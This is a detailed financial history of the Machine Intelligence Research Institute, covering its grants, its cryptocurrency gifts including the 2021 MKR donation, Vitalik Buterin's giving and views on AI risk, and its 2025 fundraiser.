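Meanwhile, MIRI's spending had almost tripled in two years. The table uses figures from the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. These differ slightly from MIRI's own totals because of accounting rules.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.28 million | $1.76 million | $3.10 million |
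| 2017 | $5.85 million | $2.12 million | $7.65 million |
| 2018 | $5.52 million | $3.66 million | $8.91 million |
| 2019 | $4.55 million | $6.05 million | $8.62 million |
| 2020 | $7.63 million | $7.72 million | $9.56 million |

MIRI's net assets rose by $974,000 across 2018 and 2019, slightly less than the gift from Canada. Without that gift, MIRI would have ended the two years with about the same reserves it started with and a much larger payroll.

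At the end of 2017, MIRI's net assets equalled about 2.7 years of its planned spending for 2018. At the start of 2020, MIRI had more money but estimated its runway at only 1.2 to 1.4 years, because it planned to spend $6.8 million that year.

MIRI said salaries were the vast majority of its expenses. Wages were a somewhat smaller share in its tax returns, at 53% of spending in 2019, though that figure excludes benefits, payroll taxes and contractors. Wages rose from $1.17 million in 2017 to $3.21 million in 2019. MIRI had added eight researchers in two years, with a ninth due in February 2020, so it had nearly met its goal of ten. It planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

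Suppose a charity receives a single gift of $1 million and hires five researchers who each cost $200,000 a year. The gift pays for them for one year, and the charity then needs another $1 million every year to keep them. It can cancel a workshop or postpone a renovation fairly easily, but it can reduce its payroll only by cutting people's pay or dismissing them. Some of MIRI's staff had moved to Berkeley for the job or needed visas. Dismissals would have been especially damaging to MIRI because it published little, so the people it dismissed would presumably have taken much of what it had learned with them.

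This is also why MIRI wanted a long runway. It said reserves gave it the confidence to "make and stand behind our salary and other financial commitments". Programmers with offers from technology companies have good reason to ask whether a charity will still be able to pay them in eighteen months.

The failed fundraiser did little damage by itself. MIRI missed its target by about $399,000, or three weeks of planned spending, and its runway was only slightly below the 1.25 to 1.5 years it had wanted. The gap between regular income and the new budget was a bigger problem. If contributions had stayed at their 2019 level, MIRI's planned spending for 2020 would have exceeded them by about $2.25 million. Reserves could have covered a gap of that size for almost four years, but they would have run out sooner if MIRI kept growing.

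### Open Philanthropy fills the gap

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research but thought it had a real chance of being extremely valuable. MIRI's spending then grew, and the yearly payment of $1.25 million covered only a third of it in 2018.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a further two-year grant of $2,652,500, first awarded in February 2019 and increased that November. Open Philanthropy's payments to MIRI in 2019 were probably about $2.8 million, or roughly 60% of MIRI's contributions that year, compared with 21% in 2017.

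In early 2020, MIRI (2020) announced a grant of $7,703,750 over two years, its largest so far. With about $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 award, this gave MIRI an average of $4.38 million a year, around 60% of what it expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. At the same time, it received $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for effective altruist donors, and $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, half the $600,000 MIRI had counted on.

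Part of the largest grant was also originally going to come from cryptocurrency. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists its own share as $6,243,750 in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to give the other $1.46 million. Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him, and other funders supplied his full share.

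Open Philanthropy said it saw the pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before, and that a committee had set the figure by combining its members' judgments. MIRI's larger budget may explain the increase, since a funder that wants to cover about half of a charity's costs has to give more when those costs rise. If the committee reasoned that way, the windfalls of 2017 helped MIRI grow and Open Philanthropy later paid much of the cost. But the committee may instead have thought that a larger MIRI was worth paying for.

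By this point MIRI depended on a few large funders, whose money came only partly from cryptocurrency. In 2018, Open Philanthropy, the Canadian investor and the Long-Term Future Fund supplied about 58% of its income. Nick Beckstead had a role in the decisions of two of these funders. He investigated Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant and, as administrator of the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended $489,000 of the $529,000 that the fund gave MIRI in 2018. About a third of MIRI's income that year depended at least partly on his judgment.

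Open Philanthropy's multi-year grants were easier to plan around than gifts of ether, but losing a funder that covers 60% of the budget would hurt far more than losing a donor who has already given $1 million. If Open Philanthropy had made no new grant in 2020 and spending had still been $7.7 million, MIRI would have ended the year with about nine months of reserves, assuming that half of the actual grant counted towards 2020. With the grant, MIRI had funding for most of its budget until the end of 2021.

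## The MKR gift of 2021 and its spending limits

In May 2021 MIRI announced that an anonymous cryptocurrency investor had given it 3,001 MKR, which it had sold for $15,592,829. The gift was twice as large as Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant, which was still running when MIRI received it. People who hold MKR vote on how to run MakerDAO, a lending project on Ethereum that issues a stablecoin meant to stay worth one dollar.

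MIRI has linked this donor to both the ether gift of 2017 and the gift of 2018. Each was worth about $1 million, so the donor's total is about $16.6 million whichever one is counted. That is more than Open Philanthropy's total, which MIRI put at $15.9 million in April 2026.

### A sale near the record price

MIRI got $15.6 million for the 3,001 tokens, an average of $5,196 each. MKR had reached a record of just under $6,300 on 3 May, according to BeInCrypto (2021), after rising almost tenfold since the start of the year. In January the same tokens would have been worth about $1.8 million.

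MIRI did not announce when it received or sold the tokens, but its accounts suggest that it sold them quickly. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024), $11,085,297 of time-restricted money remained at the end of 2022. MIRI could spend $2.5 million of the gift in each of 2021 and 2022, and adding that $5 million back gives an original value of $16,085,297, or $5,360 a token. That is $492,468 more than the sale brought in. The 2021 tax return in ProPublica's collection includes a similar loss of $495,133 on sales of assets.

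MIRI probably recorded the gift at its value on arrival and then lost about 3% while selling it. MKR's price had multiplied within four months, so such a small loss suggests that MIRI sold within days or a few weeks. The gift was about a third of 1% of all the MKR in circulation, and selling that much may have lowered the price a little.

Holding the tokens would have cost far more. In September 2023 Vitalik Buterin sold 500 MKR of his own for ether worth about $580,000 (The Daily Hodl, *Ethereum Creator Vitalik Buterin Sells All Remaining MKR Tokens*, 2023), or $1,160 a token. At that price MIRI's 3,001 tokens would have fetched about $3.5 million, 22% of what it received. The $12.1 million difference is close to two years of MIRI's spending.

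This comparison depends on a single trade. Two days before it, MakerDAO's founder had proposed building a new blockchain for the project from the code of another network, Solana, and the news may have affected the price. MIRI could also have sold at a better time in between. But the reasons for selling McCaleb's XRP early applied even more strongly here, because this gift was larger than MIRI's total assets at the end of 2020.

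MIRI has kept one small batch of tokens. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 list 979,542 lumens, the currency of the Stellar network, which were worth $126,085 when MIRI received them. Their value fell 40% during 2025, from about $327,000 to $196,000. MIRI can easily afford that loss, but a 40% fall in the MKR gift would have cost it $6.2 million, roughly a year's budget.

### What the limits did

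Under the donor's terms, MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the gift each calendar year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. MIRI compared the arrangement to "a multi-year grant" in its newsletter.

The comparison is fair, since MIRI could plan around the yearly sums as it did with Open Philanthropy's grants. The gift was also safer than a grant paid in instalments, because MIRI already had the money and did not depend on the donor to keep paying.

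These limits would have exposed MIRI to a fall in the token's price if it had not sold everything at once. If MIRI had kept the tokens and sold only enough each year to raise its allowance, it would have sold 481 in 2021 for $2.5 million. Holding the other 2,520 until September 2023 would have brought in $2.9 million more, for a total of $5.4 million, about a third of what MIRI got from the immediate sale. A donor who wants to spread a gift of tokens over several years can avoid this risk by setting the limits in dollars and letting the charity sell immediately, as this donor did.

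The limits may not have changed how much MIRI spent. At the end of 2022 MIRI had $12.2 million that no donor had restricted, and on 1 January it could add another $2.5 million from the gift. It spent $7.1 million in 2023. In both 2023 and 2024, the limit would have stopped MIRI only if it had wanted to spend about twice as much as it did.

MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $6.8 million in 2021 and $5.3 million in 2022. Its doubts about its research in those years explain the slow spending better than the donor's limits do, because in the same week as the MKR announcement it also received $4.4 million in ether from Buterin with no yearly limit. The limits may still have discouraged a large expansion, since after the windfalls of 2017 MIRI had overspent its next budget by a third.

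In late 2021 MIRI also offered a bounty through its Visible Thoughts Project, which collected stories annotated with the reasoning behind them for use in training language models. Despite the timing, there is no good reason to think the MKR donor asked for the bounty. The yearly limit was the only condition MIRI announced on the gift, and the audited accounts from 2022 onwards show no restricted fund for the project. MIRI could have paid for it from the year's $2.5 million or from its other reserves.

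### Living on reserves

The limits make MIRI's finances after 2021 look worse than they were. Accounting rules count the whole gift as income in the year it arrives, even if the charity can't yet spend most of it. MIRI therefore had a very large surplus in 2021 and a deficit in each of the next three years, as it spent money it had already received.

The first three columns of figures below come from ProPublica's collection of tax returns. The last column comes from MIRI's audited accounts, except the 2021 figure, which is the 2022 balance plus $2.5 million.

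| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end | Part of the MKR gift not yet available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $25.77 million | $6.81 million | $29.61 million | $13.59 million |
| 2022 | $1.60 million | $5.33 million | $23.76 million | $11.09 million |
| 2023 | $1.20 million | $6.88 million | $19.66 million | $8.59 million |
| 2024 | $0.60 million | $6.51 million | $15.24 million | $6.09 million |

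The yearly $2.5 million equalled 47% of MIRI's spending in 2022, when spending was the lowest since 2018, and between 36% and 38% in the other three years. Contributions from 2022 to 2024 totalled $3.4 million, which covered 18% of spending and was less than half of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant.

MIRI still faced market risk after selling the MKR, because it put part of its reserves into shares. It lost $2.1 million on its investments in 2022, nearly as much as that year's allowance from the gift, but more than recovered the loss by making $1.5 million in 2023 and $1.4 million in 2024. The fall of roughly a fifth in the value of its shares was manageable, whereas MKR fell by nearly four-fifths between MIRI's sale and Buterin's.

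MIRI did not run a fundraiser from 2020 to 2024. In late 2024, it said this was because of major support in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research plans. It had intended to run one in 2024 but found it had just over two years of reserves, which met its usual target. It expected to end the year with $16 million, after spending $5.6 million.

Both of those forecasts were somewhat optimistic. According to MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024 and had $15.0 million in cash, investments and similar assets at the end of the year. The accounts list the $6.1 million of restricted MKR money as unavailable for the next twelve months, but the announced terms allowed MIRI to spend it from the start of 2025. The $15.0 million would still have lasted a little over two years at the $6.5 million to $7 million MIRI expected to spend in 2025.

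MIRI's net assets at the end of 2024 were slightly smaller than the MKR gift. Without the gift, and with the same spending, it would have had about $14.0 million at the end of 2021, $8.2 million a year later, and $4.1 million at the end of 2023, and would have run out of money around the end of 2024. If it had received the tokens but sold them at the September 2023 price, it would have finished 2024 with about $3.1 million, enough for six months of spending.

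These calculations leave out whatever MIRI earned or lost by investing the gift. They also leave other donations unchanged, though other funders would probably have given more to a poorer MIRI. Still, without the gift, MIRI would have needed about $9 million more to have two years of reserves at the end of 2023, and its last fundraiser had brought in $0.6 million. It would almost certainly have had to cut its budget sharply or find another very large donor by 2023.

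### Changing strategy without asking donors

In late 2020 and 2021, MIRI began to scale back its research on how to build superintelligent AI safely because it had concluded that the work was going far too slowly, both at MIRI and elsewhere. It reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022 and started to move into communications and governance in 2023.

The change began before the MKR gift arrived, so the gift can't have caused it, but the gift did let MIRI take its time. In 2022 MIRI had lost confidence in its main programme and had not settled on another. A fundraiser that year would have had to offer donors either a plan MIRI no longer believed in or no definite plan. A charity that needs money has a strong reason to keep running the programme its supporters know, even after its staff have stopped expecting it to work.

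The reserves also limited the effect of the cutbacks on staff. Total spending fell by 31% between 2020 and 2022, but wages fell by only 14%, from $4.1 million to $3.5 million. Most of the savings came from other parts of the budget. Some researchers could stay while MIRI decided what to do next, though they would have lost their jobs at a charity with six months of money.

MIRI's spending on outreach rose from $0.2 million in 2022 to $0.9 million in 2023 and $1.8 million in 2024, when it was 27% of the budget. Research spending rose from $3.6 million in 2022 to $5.1 million in 2023, then fell to $3.2 million in 2024. Some of the research spending may have been for governance, since MIRI (2025) counts most of its governance work as research in its budget for 2026. The rise in 2023 suggests that MIRI still had enough money to keep much of its old work going while it built the new teams.

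One could object that the gift spared MIRI a test it should have faced, since a fundraiser shows a charity whether people who follow its work think it is worth paying for. MIRI's 2019 fundraiser had fallen short, and several donors had complained that MIRI kept its research private. The next fundraiser would have shown whether donors were losing patience, but one very rich supporter gave enough for MIRI to stop asking. MIRI then spent $25.5 million over four years, first on research that it came to regard as too slow and then on a strategy that its donors had never been asked to fund.

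Some readers commented on how little MIRI said about its work. One commenter on its late 2024 update found it odd that the post had "barely any details of things you've actually done this year". Another comment, on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, requested a list of several years' outputs and budgets. Its writer thought that withholding work might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money, but that it was a poor way to raise a lot from the public. The MKR gift fits the description of a large private donation well, and MIRI received it two and a half years after announcing that it would keep much of its research private.

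The objection is weaker for 2021 and 2022 than for the years that followed. Few small donors could judge MIRI's mathematics, and they could have told MIRI little except that progress was slow, which it already knew. The MKR donor had also given before and presumably knew about the privacy policy, so the gift showed confidence in MIRI, though from only one person. Donors who liked the old research might also have opposed a change that MIRI had good reasons to make.

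By 2023, though, MIRI had a new direction that anyone could understand and judge. Even with full reserves, it could have asked donors to fund that direction and learned early how much they supported it. Instead it hired first. In 2024 it also moved into a larger office, spent $282,000 fitting it out, and ended the year committed to $1.25 million in rent through 2027. If donors had then not supported the new strategy, MIRI would have had to undo some of this. It would have had two years to do so, which would have limited the damage, but learning earlier would still have been useful.

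MIRI seems to have accepted part of this criticism. It wrote in late 2024 that it did not know how many of the people who funded its research in 2019 would also pay for communications and policy work, and that it might have to scale back drastically if too few did. It asked for donations partly to get an early sign of what to expect. A member of its communications team told the commenter that much of the year had gone into hiring and preparing long projects, and that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal the next year.

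## Vitalik Buterin's gifts and his reasons

Vitalik Buterin sent MIRI 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, the day before it announced the MKR gift. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, which he created at 19 according to Fortune (2023), and has since become almost as well known for his long essays on technology and society. Unlike the anonymous investors, he has talked publicly about AI, charity and the movement around MIRI, so he is the easiest of these donors to understand, although he gave most of his explanations years after the gifts.

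### What he gave to MIRI

MIRI called the ether a surprise and ranked it the third-largest contribution to its research, behind the MKR and Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant. The gift equalled almost two-thirds of MIRI's 2021 spending.

Buterin's other large gift was ether, donated in December 2017. MIRI first valued it at $763,970, but $764,970 appears in a later review of the year, so one figure is presumably a typo. It was the largest donation of that fundraiser, which would have raised about $1.74 million without it, well above the top target of $1.25 million.

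In 2021 MIRI also said that Buterin had already given it more than $1 million. At least $235,000 of that must have come in gifts that MIRI did not itemise, so he had donated more than once before 2021. The smaller cryptocurrency gifts MIRI received totalled less than $235,000 in each of 2017 and 2018, so he probably spread the unitemised gifts over several years, made them in another year or gave dollars.

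By May 2021 Buterin had therefore given MIRI at least $5.4 million, about as much as it spent in 2022. Any gifts he made over the next three years must have been much smaller, because MIRI received so little from all its donors combined in that time.

### Tokens he had not asked for

Buterin's giving in May 2021 was prompted by unsolicited gifts of "meme coins", not by the high price of ether. The creators of Shiba Inu (SHIB), who hoped it would become the next Dogecoin, had sent a huge quantity of it to his wallet, which let them advertise that he owned half the supply. Other meme coins arrived in the same way. According to *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion*, a post on an effective altruist forum, the tokens were worth about $13 billion on paper at their peak.

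Nobody could have sold the tokens for nearly that much, because a large sale would have used up the buyers and pushed the price down. Buterin expected a crash and wanted to sell first. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, describes how Buterin phoned his stepmother in Canada, had her read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet, and added it to another 78-digit number on a paper in his backpack. The sum was presumably his wallet's private key, the secret number that authorises transfers. An Ethereum key can have up to 78 digits, and someone who stole only one of the papers could not have worked out the key.

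Buterin sold what he could for ether and gave about $50 million to GiveWell, which recommends charities and works mainly on global health. In the same few days, he gave smaller amounts of ether to MIRI and to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules in poor countries. The values below use a price of about $4,170 per ether, which is implied by MIRI's figure for the gift it received.

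| Recipient | Ether | Approximate value | Share of the three gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 13,292 | $55.4 million | 90% |
| MIRI | 1,050 | $4.4 million | 7% |
| Charter Cities Institute | 500 | $2.1 million | 3% |

He gave away many of the remaining meme tokens directly. ForkLog reports that he sent 49.3 trillion AKITA, then worth more than $400 million, to Gitcoin, a platform for open-source software. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) puts the SHIB and other tokens he sent to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid fund, at $1.2 billion. The Methuselah Foundation, which works against ageing, received tokens worth about $330 million on paper. Buterin also gave SHIB to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons.

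Prices dropped sharply once news of the transfers spread, so the paper values are a poor guide to what the charities received. Buterin expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million for its SHIB. It got roughly $500 million, and Malwa says CryptoRelief got about as much for a similar amount of SHIB. CryptoRelief spent part of the proceeds on medical infrastructure in India and part on Balvi, a research initiative of Buterin's.

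Since these outcomes surprised him, the amounts he expected are better evidence of his priorities. The following shares leave out Gitcoin and the Methuselah Foundation, because it is unclear what he thought their tokens would fetch. If he also expected CryptoRelief to raise $10 million to $25 million, MIRI and FLI together made up 18% to 26% of what he thought he was giving, and GiveWell and CryptoRelief made up 72% to 80%. MIRI and FLI's share of the money actually raised was nearly half, because FLI sold its meme coins very successfully.

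This split suggests that Buterin, like the Canadian investor who gave more to bed nets than to MIRI, was not certain of disaster. But the small share for MIRI doesn't show that he thought little of it. MIRI spent less than $7 million that year and would have struggled to use $55 million well, whereas GiveWell could pass that much on to other charities. If he wanted to give each group an amount it could use, his gift to MIRI was fairly generous.

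Buterin appears to hedge his giving across causes. In a March 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast about effective altruism (EA), he said that he had spread the SHIB money widely and that the largest share had gone to global public health. He called this "a very internet EA take, but definitely not a Berkeley take". "Berkeley" here means the circles there that concentrate on AI. He also compared his giving to his diet, in which he follows several competing theories a little and none strictly.

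### Whether effective altruists steered him

According to the forum post, effective altruists helped persuade Buterin to sell the tokens and donate the money. Members of Facebook groups for effective altruist investors tried to persuade him by writing to him and getting people closer to him to raise the idea. He made his donations less than two days after their discussions began.

The timing is weaker evidence of the investors' influence than it seems. The soaring SHIB price gave them a reason to write to Buterin and gave him a reason to sell, so he would probably have sold around the time they wrote even if he had never read a message. One of the people involved said they did not know how much influence they had had, and the post came from someone with no connection to any of them. In the account Malwa reports, Buterin sold to get out before the bubble burst.

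Buterin also already knew about MIRI, which he had supported since at least 2017. He told 80,000 Hours that he had absorbed effective altruism (EA) by reading GiveWell, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, and LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking that Yudkowsky started. By 2021 he "fully identified as EA".

The messages may have led him to act a day or two sooner, which could have been worth a lot of money because the price was so unstable. But the movement probably influenced him mainly through years of reading. This is a looser tie than membership of a social circle, and it is hard to separate from agreement with the ideas, because Yudkowsky's writing promoted both the community and its worries about AI.

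### A shared problem, then a 10% risk

Buterin was interested in the kind of problem MIRI studies well before his first large gift. In July 2016 he published an essay urging people who design cryptocurrencies and people who study existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future) to learn from each other. He thought both were trying to control something complex and clever with rules that are simple and hard to change. A blockchain relies on a fixed program to keep self-interested people honest. The designers of an advanced AI have to specify a goal for a machine that may become far cleverer than they are. If they tell it to cure cancer, it may conclude that killing everyone is the surest method.

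He illustrated the difference with invented IQ scores. In a cryptocurrency, rules with an IQ of 5 have to control people with an IQ of 150, while in AI safety, people with an IQ of 150 have to control machines with an IQ of 6,000.

The essay listed methods that each field could borrow from the other. One was to build in delays. The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum, had just run into trouble, and its developers had a chance to rescue the money only because its rules delayed every action. Another was formal verification, in which one program proves that another will always obey some rule, such as never taking a certain action in less than seven days. Buterin also suggested that blockchain designers could use an idea from AI safety, in which programs cooperate by each committing to treat others better if they have made the same commitment. This idea was close to the mathematics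 of decision-making that MIRI worked on at the time.

This reads more like an engineer's curiosity than alarm. Buterin did not say how likely a catastrophe was, and judging by the essay alone, he might have supported MIRI simply because he liked its research. He thanked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, for comments on the draft, so he already knew at least one person involved in that work.

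The danger is much more prominent in his later writing. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted society to embrace technology with fewer doubts. Buterin agreed that technology had made life enormously better and thought that delaying it by even a decade would be very harmful. But he made an exception for AI, which he called fundamentally different from other technology and deserving of unique care. His general proposal was "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. He thanked Soares and Tallinn, among others, for comments, but Soares helped after the gifts, so this doesn't show that he and Buterin were close when Buterin gave.

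In 2023 Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 10%. A year later he told 80,000 Hours that he had lowered it to 8% or 9%, mainly because AI seemed to have improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before. He also thought AI companies might have become more careful.

MIRI's leaders are far more pessimistic. Soares (2026) calls for immediate action in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. But the extinction he and Yudkowsky predict in their book depends on someone building superintelligence, while Buterin's 10% also covers futures in which nobody does. If Buterin thought there was a 50% chance of someone building it, his figure would imply a 20% chance of catastrophe in that case. To agree with the book, he would have to put the chance of anyone building it at only about 10%. That seems unlikely, since he told 80,000 Hours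 that AI had reached roughly human level in 2022 or 2023 and that the list of things it can't do would keep shrinking.

If the terrible outcome were extinction, a 10% risk would mean an expected 800 million deaths in a world of eight billion people. Buterin also said in the interview that he still believed in the effective altruist principle that the scale of a problem matters. Someone with these beliefs has good reason to give to MIRI without sharing its near-certainty. They also have good reason to give to other causes, because there would be a 90% chance that the terrible outcome didn't happen and people still needed help such as bed nets.

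But his estimates are poor evidence of what he believed in 2017 or 2021. He said that the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 had alerted many people to the danger, and his own concern may have changed then too.

### Slowing down without handing over control

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, suggested that 10% was almost the most inconvenient estimate to have. If the risk were one in a thousand, he said, the benefits of AI would justify going faster, and if it were one in two, continuing on the present path would be crazy. Buterin agreed and compared it with Covid, which was dangerous enough to demand a response but not dangerous enough for people to agree on one.

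His statements since then show the same difficulty. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) quotes a February 2026 post in which he rejected "undifferentiated acceleration" towards machines as capable as people. RT's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance* (2026), a Spanish-language report from the Russian state broadcaster, says that five months later he said he was open to slowing or pausing AI development if circumstances justified it. He proposed that people on both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as a severe economic crisis or a large security threat. This would let those who doubt the danger say now what would change their minds.

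But he also worried, as he long had, that some proposals would leave AI in the hands of a few governments or large companies. In the 2023 essay he described polls in which he had asked people whether, if a technology was too dangerous for everyone to have, they would rather let one organisation monopolise it or delay it for ten years. Large majorities chose the delay, whichever monopolist he named.

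EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* describes Buterin's criticism of a strategy known as "Plan C", in which AI companies that care about safety would get ahead of less trusted ones, push for a worldwide halt and later share out the gains. Buterin thought that if several companies tried this, they would race each other, and each would come to see its rivals as the threat. He suggested that employees who think the work is too dangerous leave and publicly explain why.

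### His complaint about the Future of Life Institute

On 13 March 2026 Buterin posted on X to distance himself from FLI. He said that in 2021 it had shown him a plan covering all the major existential risks, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true, but that it had since turned to political and cultural campaigns. By his account, FLI justified the change by saying that AI was advancing quickly and that someone had to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies.

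CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* quotes Buterin's worry about "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools". According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, he feared that such campaigns could "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended it. His example was FLI's work on biological weapons, which relied mainly on building refusals into AI models and DNA-making machines. People can get around such safeguards, for instance by retraining a model. He thought a movement that relied on them could end up demanding a ban on open-source AI, and then backing one trusted company to dominate the world.

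He also objected to regulation because governments that restrict a dangerous technology usually exempt their own security agencies, and Malwa reports that he saw those agencies as a frequent source of the danger. But he praised FLI's research on avoiding concentrated power and a recent declaration on keeping people in charge of AI, which had support from across the political spectrum. He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before making them public.

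MIRI has also turned to political campaigning since Buterin's gift. His point about security agencies applies to the halt MIRI wants, since governments would have to enforce it and might not enforce it against themselves. A halt would presumably also restrict the most powerful open models, which he wants people to be able to use. His fear of one dominant company applies much less to MIRI, because its leaders don't want any company to build superintelligence, however good its intentions. He is open to a pause in some circumstances, so he and MIRI may disagree mostly about how soon to stop and who would be in charge.

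His gifts therefore don't show that he supports MIRI's present strategy, which did not exist when he made them. They probably helped pay for it, though, because MIRI could spend the 2021 ether on anything it liked, and its reserves from that year carried it through the change of strategy. His complaint about FLI doesn't imply that he approves of MIRI's change either. In 2021 he gave FLI more than a hundred times as much as he gave MIRI, so he had a much stronger reason to object in public to how FLI spent the money.

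## The 2025 fundraiser in a weak cryptocurrency market

By late 2025 MIRI had used up about two-thirds of the assets it held at the end of 2021. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and finish the year with $10 million in reserves. Its median projection for spending in 2026 was $8 million, so the reserves would last fifteen months. MIRI wanted two years' worth, or $16 million, so in December it opened its first fundraiser in six years to raise the other $6 million (MIRI, 2025).

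The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking programme funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, had offered to match the first $1.6 million. The other $4.4 million had to come from donors within a month. That was more than MIRI had received from everyone in 2022, 2023 and 2024 combined.

MIRI was also asking people to fund its campaign to halt the race to superintelligence instead of technical research, and it did not yet know how many past funders would. Yudkowsky and Soares's book had reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said it influenced their thinking, but producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned. Partly for lack of money, MIRI had not decided whether to hire one or two more people for its communications team or many more.

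### A late rush

About 350 donors gave $1,802,437, or 41% of the $4.4 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The match brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57% of the target.

Most of the money came in the last week. MIRI received $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on the last day. SFF would match only what donors gave by 31 December, so if giving had stopped on Christmas Eve, MIRI would also have lost about $1.1 million in matching funds. On the morning of 31 December, nearly $400,000 of the match was still unclaimed.

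Of the donors, 155 had given to MIRI before and 195 were new. The returning donors gave 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each, and the new donors gave 38%, or about $3,500 each. More than half of the donors were new, which is encouraging for MIRI after six years without an appeal, and the book may well have brought in some of them. The number of returning donors is less impressive, since MIRI had 745 contributors in 2017 alone. The great majority of its past supporters did not give in December 2025, though some may have given at other times of the year.

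### The largest fundraiser, with the match

MIRI calls this its largest fundraiser, which is true of the total, but the match accounts for nearly half of that total. The December 2017 fundraiser had a much smaller match, which came from the poker players' drive.

| | December 2017 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.5 million | $3.4 million |
| Matching money | $0.3 million | $1.6 million |
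| Direct gifts | $2.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Donors | 358 | about 350 |
| Average direct gift | about $6,200 | about $5,100 |

Direct gifts were therefore about $400,000 lower in 2025 than in 2017, a fall of 18% before inflation. MIRI's count for 2025 was just over $1.6 million in January 2026, and it later added cheques posted before the deadline, grants from donor-advised funds and employers' matching money, among other things.

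But two cryptocurrency holders, Vitalik Buterin and Christian Calderon, gave $1.13 million of the money raised in 2017. Everyone else gave about $1.07 million directly. MIRI has not published the largest gifts of December 2025, but it describes the $1.8 million as coming from "small donors", which suggests that nobody gave on Buterin's scale. If so, MIRI's ordinary supporters gave roughly two-thirds more in 2025 than in 2017.

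### Did low prices hold back the cryptocurrency donors?

MIRI suggested that one possible reason for the weak giving at the top end was the cryptocurrency market, which was down for much of the last quarter of 2025. Donors linked to cryptocurrency had given MIRI substantial support in boom years, and it said the downturn "may have reduced that channel of giving".

This is plausible because MIRI's largest cryptocurrency gifts mostly came when prices were high, and in 2019 some donors had said they were waiting for ether to recover. The market stayed weak after the fundraiser. *Current price of Ethereum for April 22, 2026* (Hostetler, 2026) lists ether at $2,404, about 35% below its price in early August 2025.

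MIRI presents this explanation only as a possibility. It has not published how much of the $1.8 million came in cryptocurrency, or said that any particular donor held back because of prices. Without at least one of these, it is impossible to tell donors who stayed away because of the market from donors who had lost interest in MIRI. Calderon and Marius van Voorden, who both gave bitcoin in December 2017, had each given less than $500 in the five years to April 2026, a period with some very high prices, so low prices in one quarter can't be the main reason these two gave so little.

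Prices were also low only by recent standards. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, values 350 ether that Tallinn gave away in January 2018 at about $434,000, or $1,240 each. Ether was worth nearly twice that in April 2026, so anyone who had held it since the first boom was still richer than they had been then. Cryptocurrency giving did not fall everywhere in 2025 either, since The Giving Block had its best year so far. A holder whose fortune had shrunk by a third might still feel poor and put off a gift, but MIRI's figures can't test this.

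Weak cryptocurrency prices alone also don't easily explain the size of the shortfall. Even if MIRI received no cryptocurrency in December 2025, adding the roughly $1.65 million in cryptocurrency it received in December 2017 would have brought the total to about $5.1 million, $900,000 short of the target. MIRI also received a large gift in May during the 2017 boom, and both of its largest gifts of 2021 came in the spring, so a December appeal is a poor test of the effect of prices.

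MIRI's change of strategy, its long absence from fundraising and competition for donations are at least as likely to have mattered. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over several other organisations in the field.

### Two donors fill the gap

MIRI missed its target, so it expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. Then in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

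| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0 million | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| About 350 donors in December | $1.8 million | 11% |
| SFF match | $1.6 million | 10% |
| Total | $16.3 million | |

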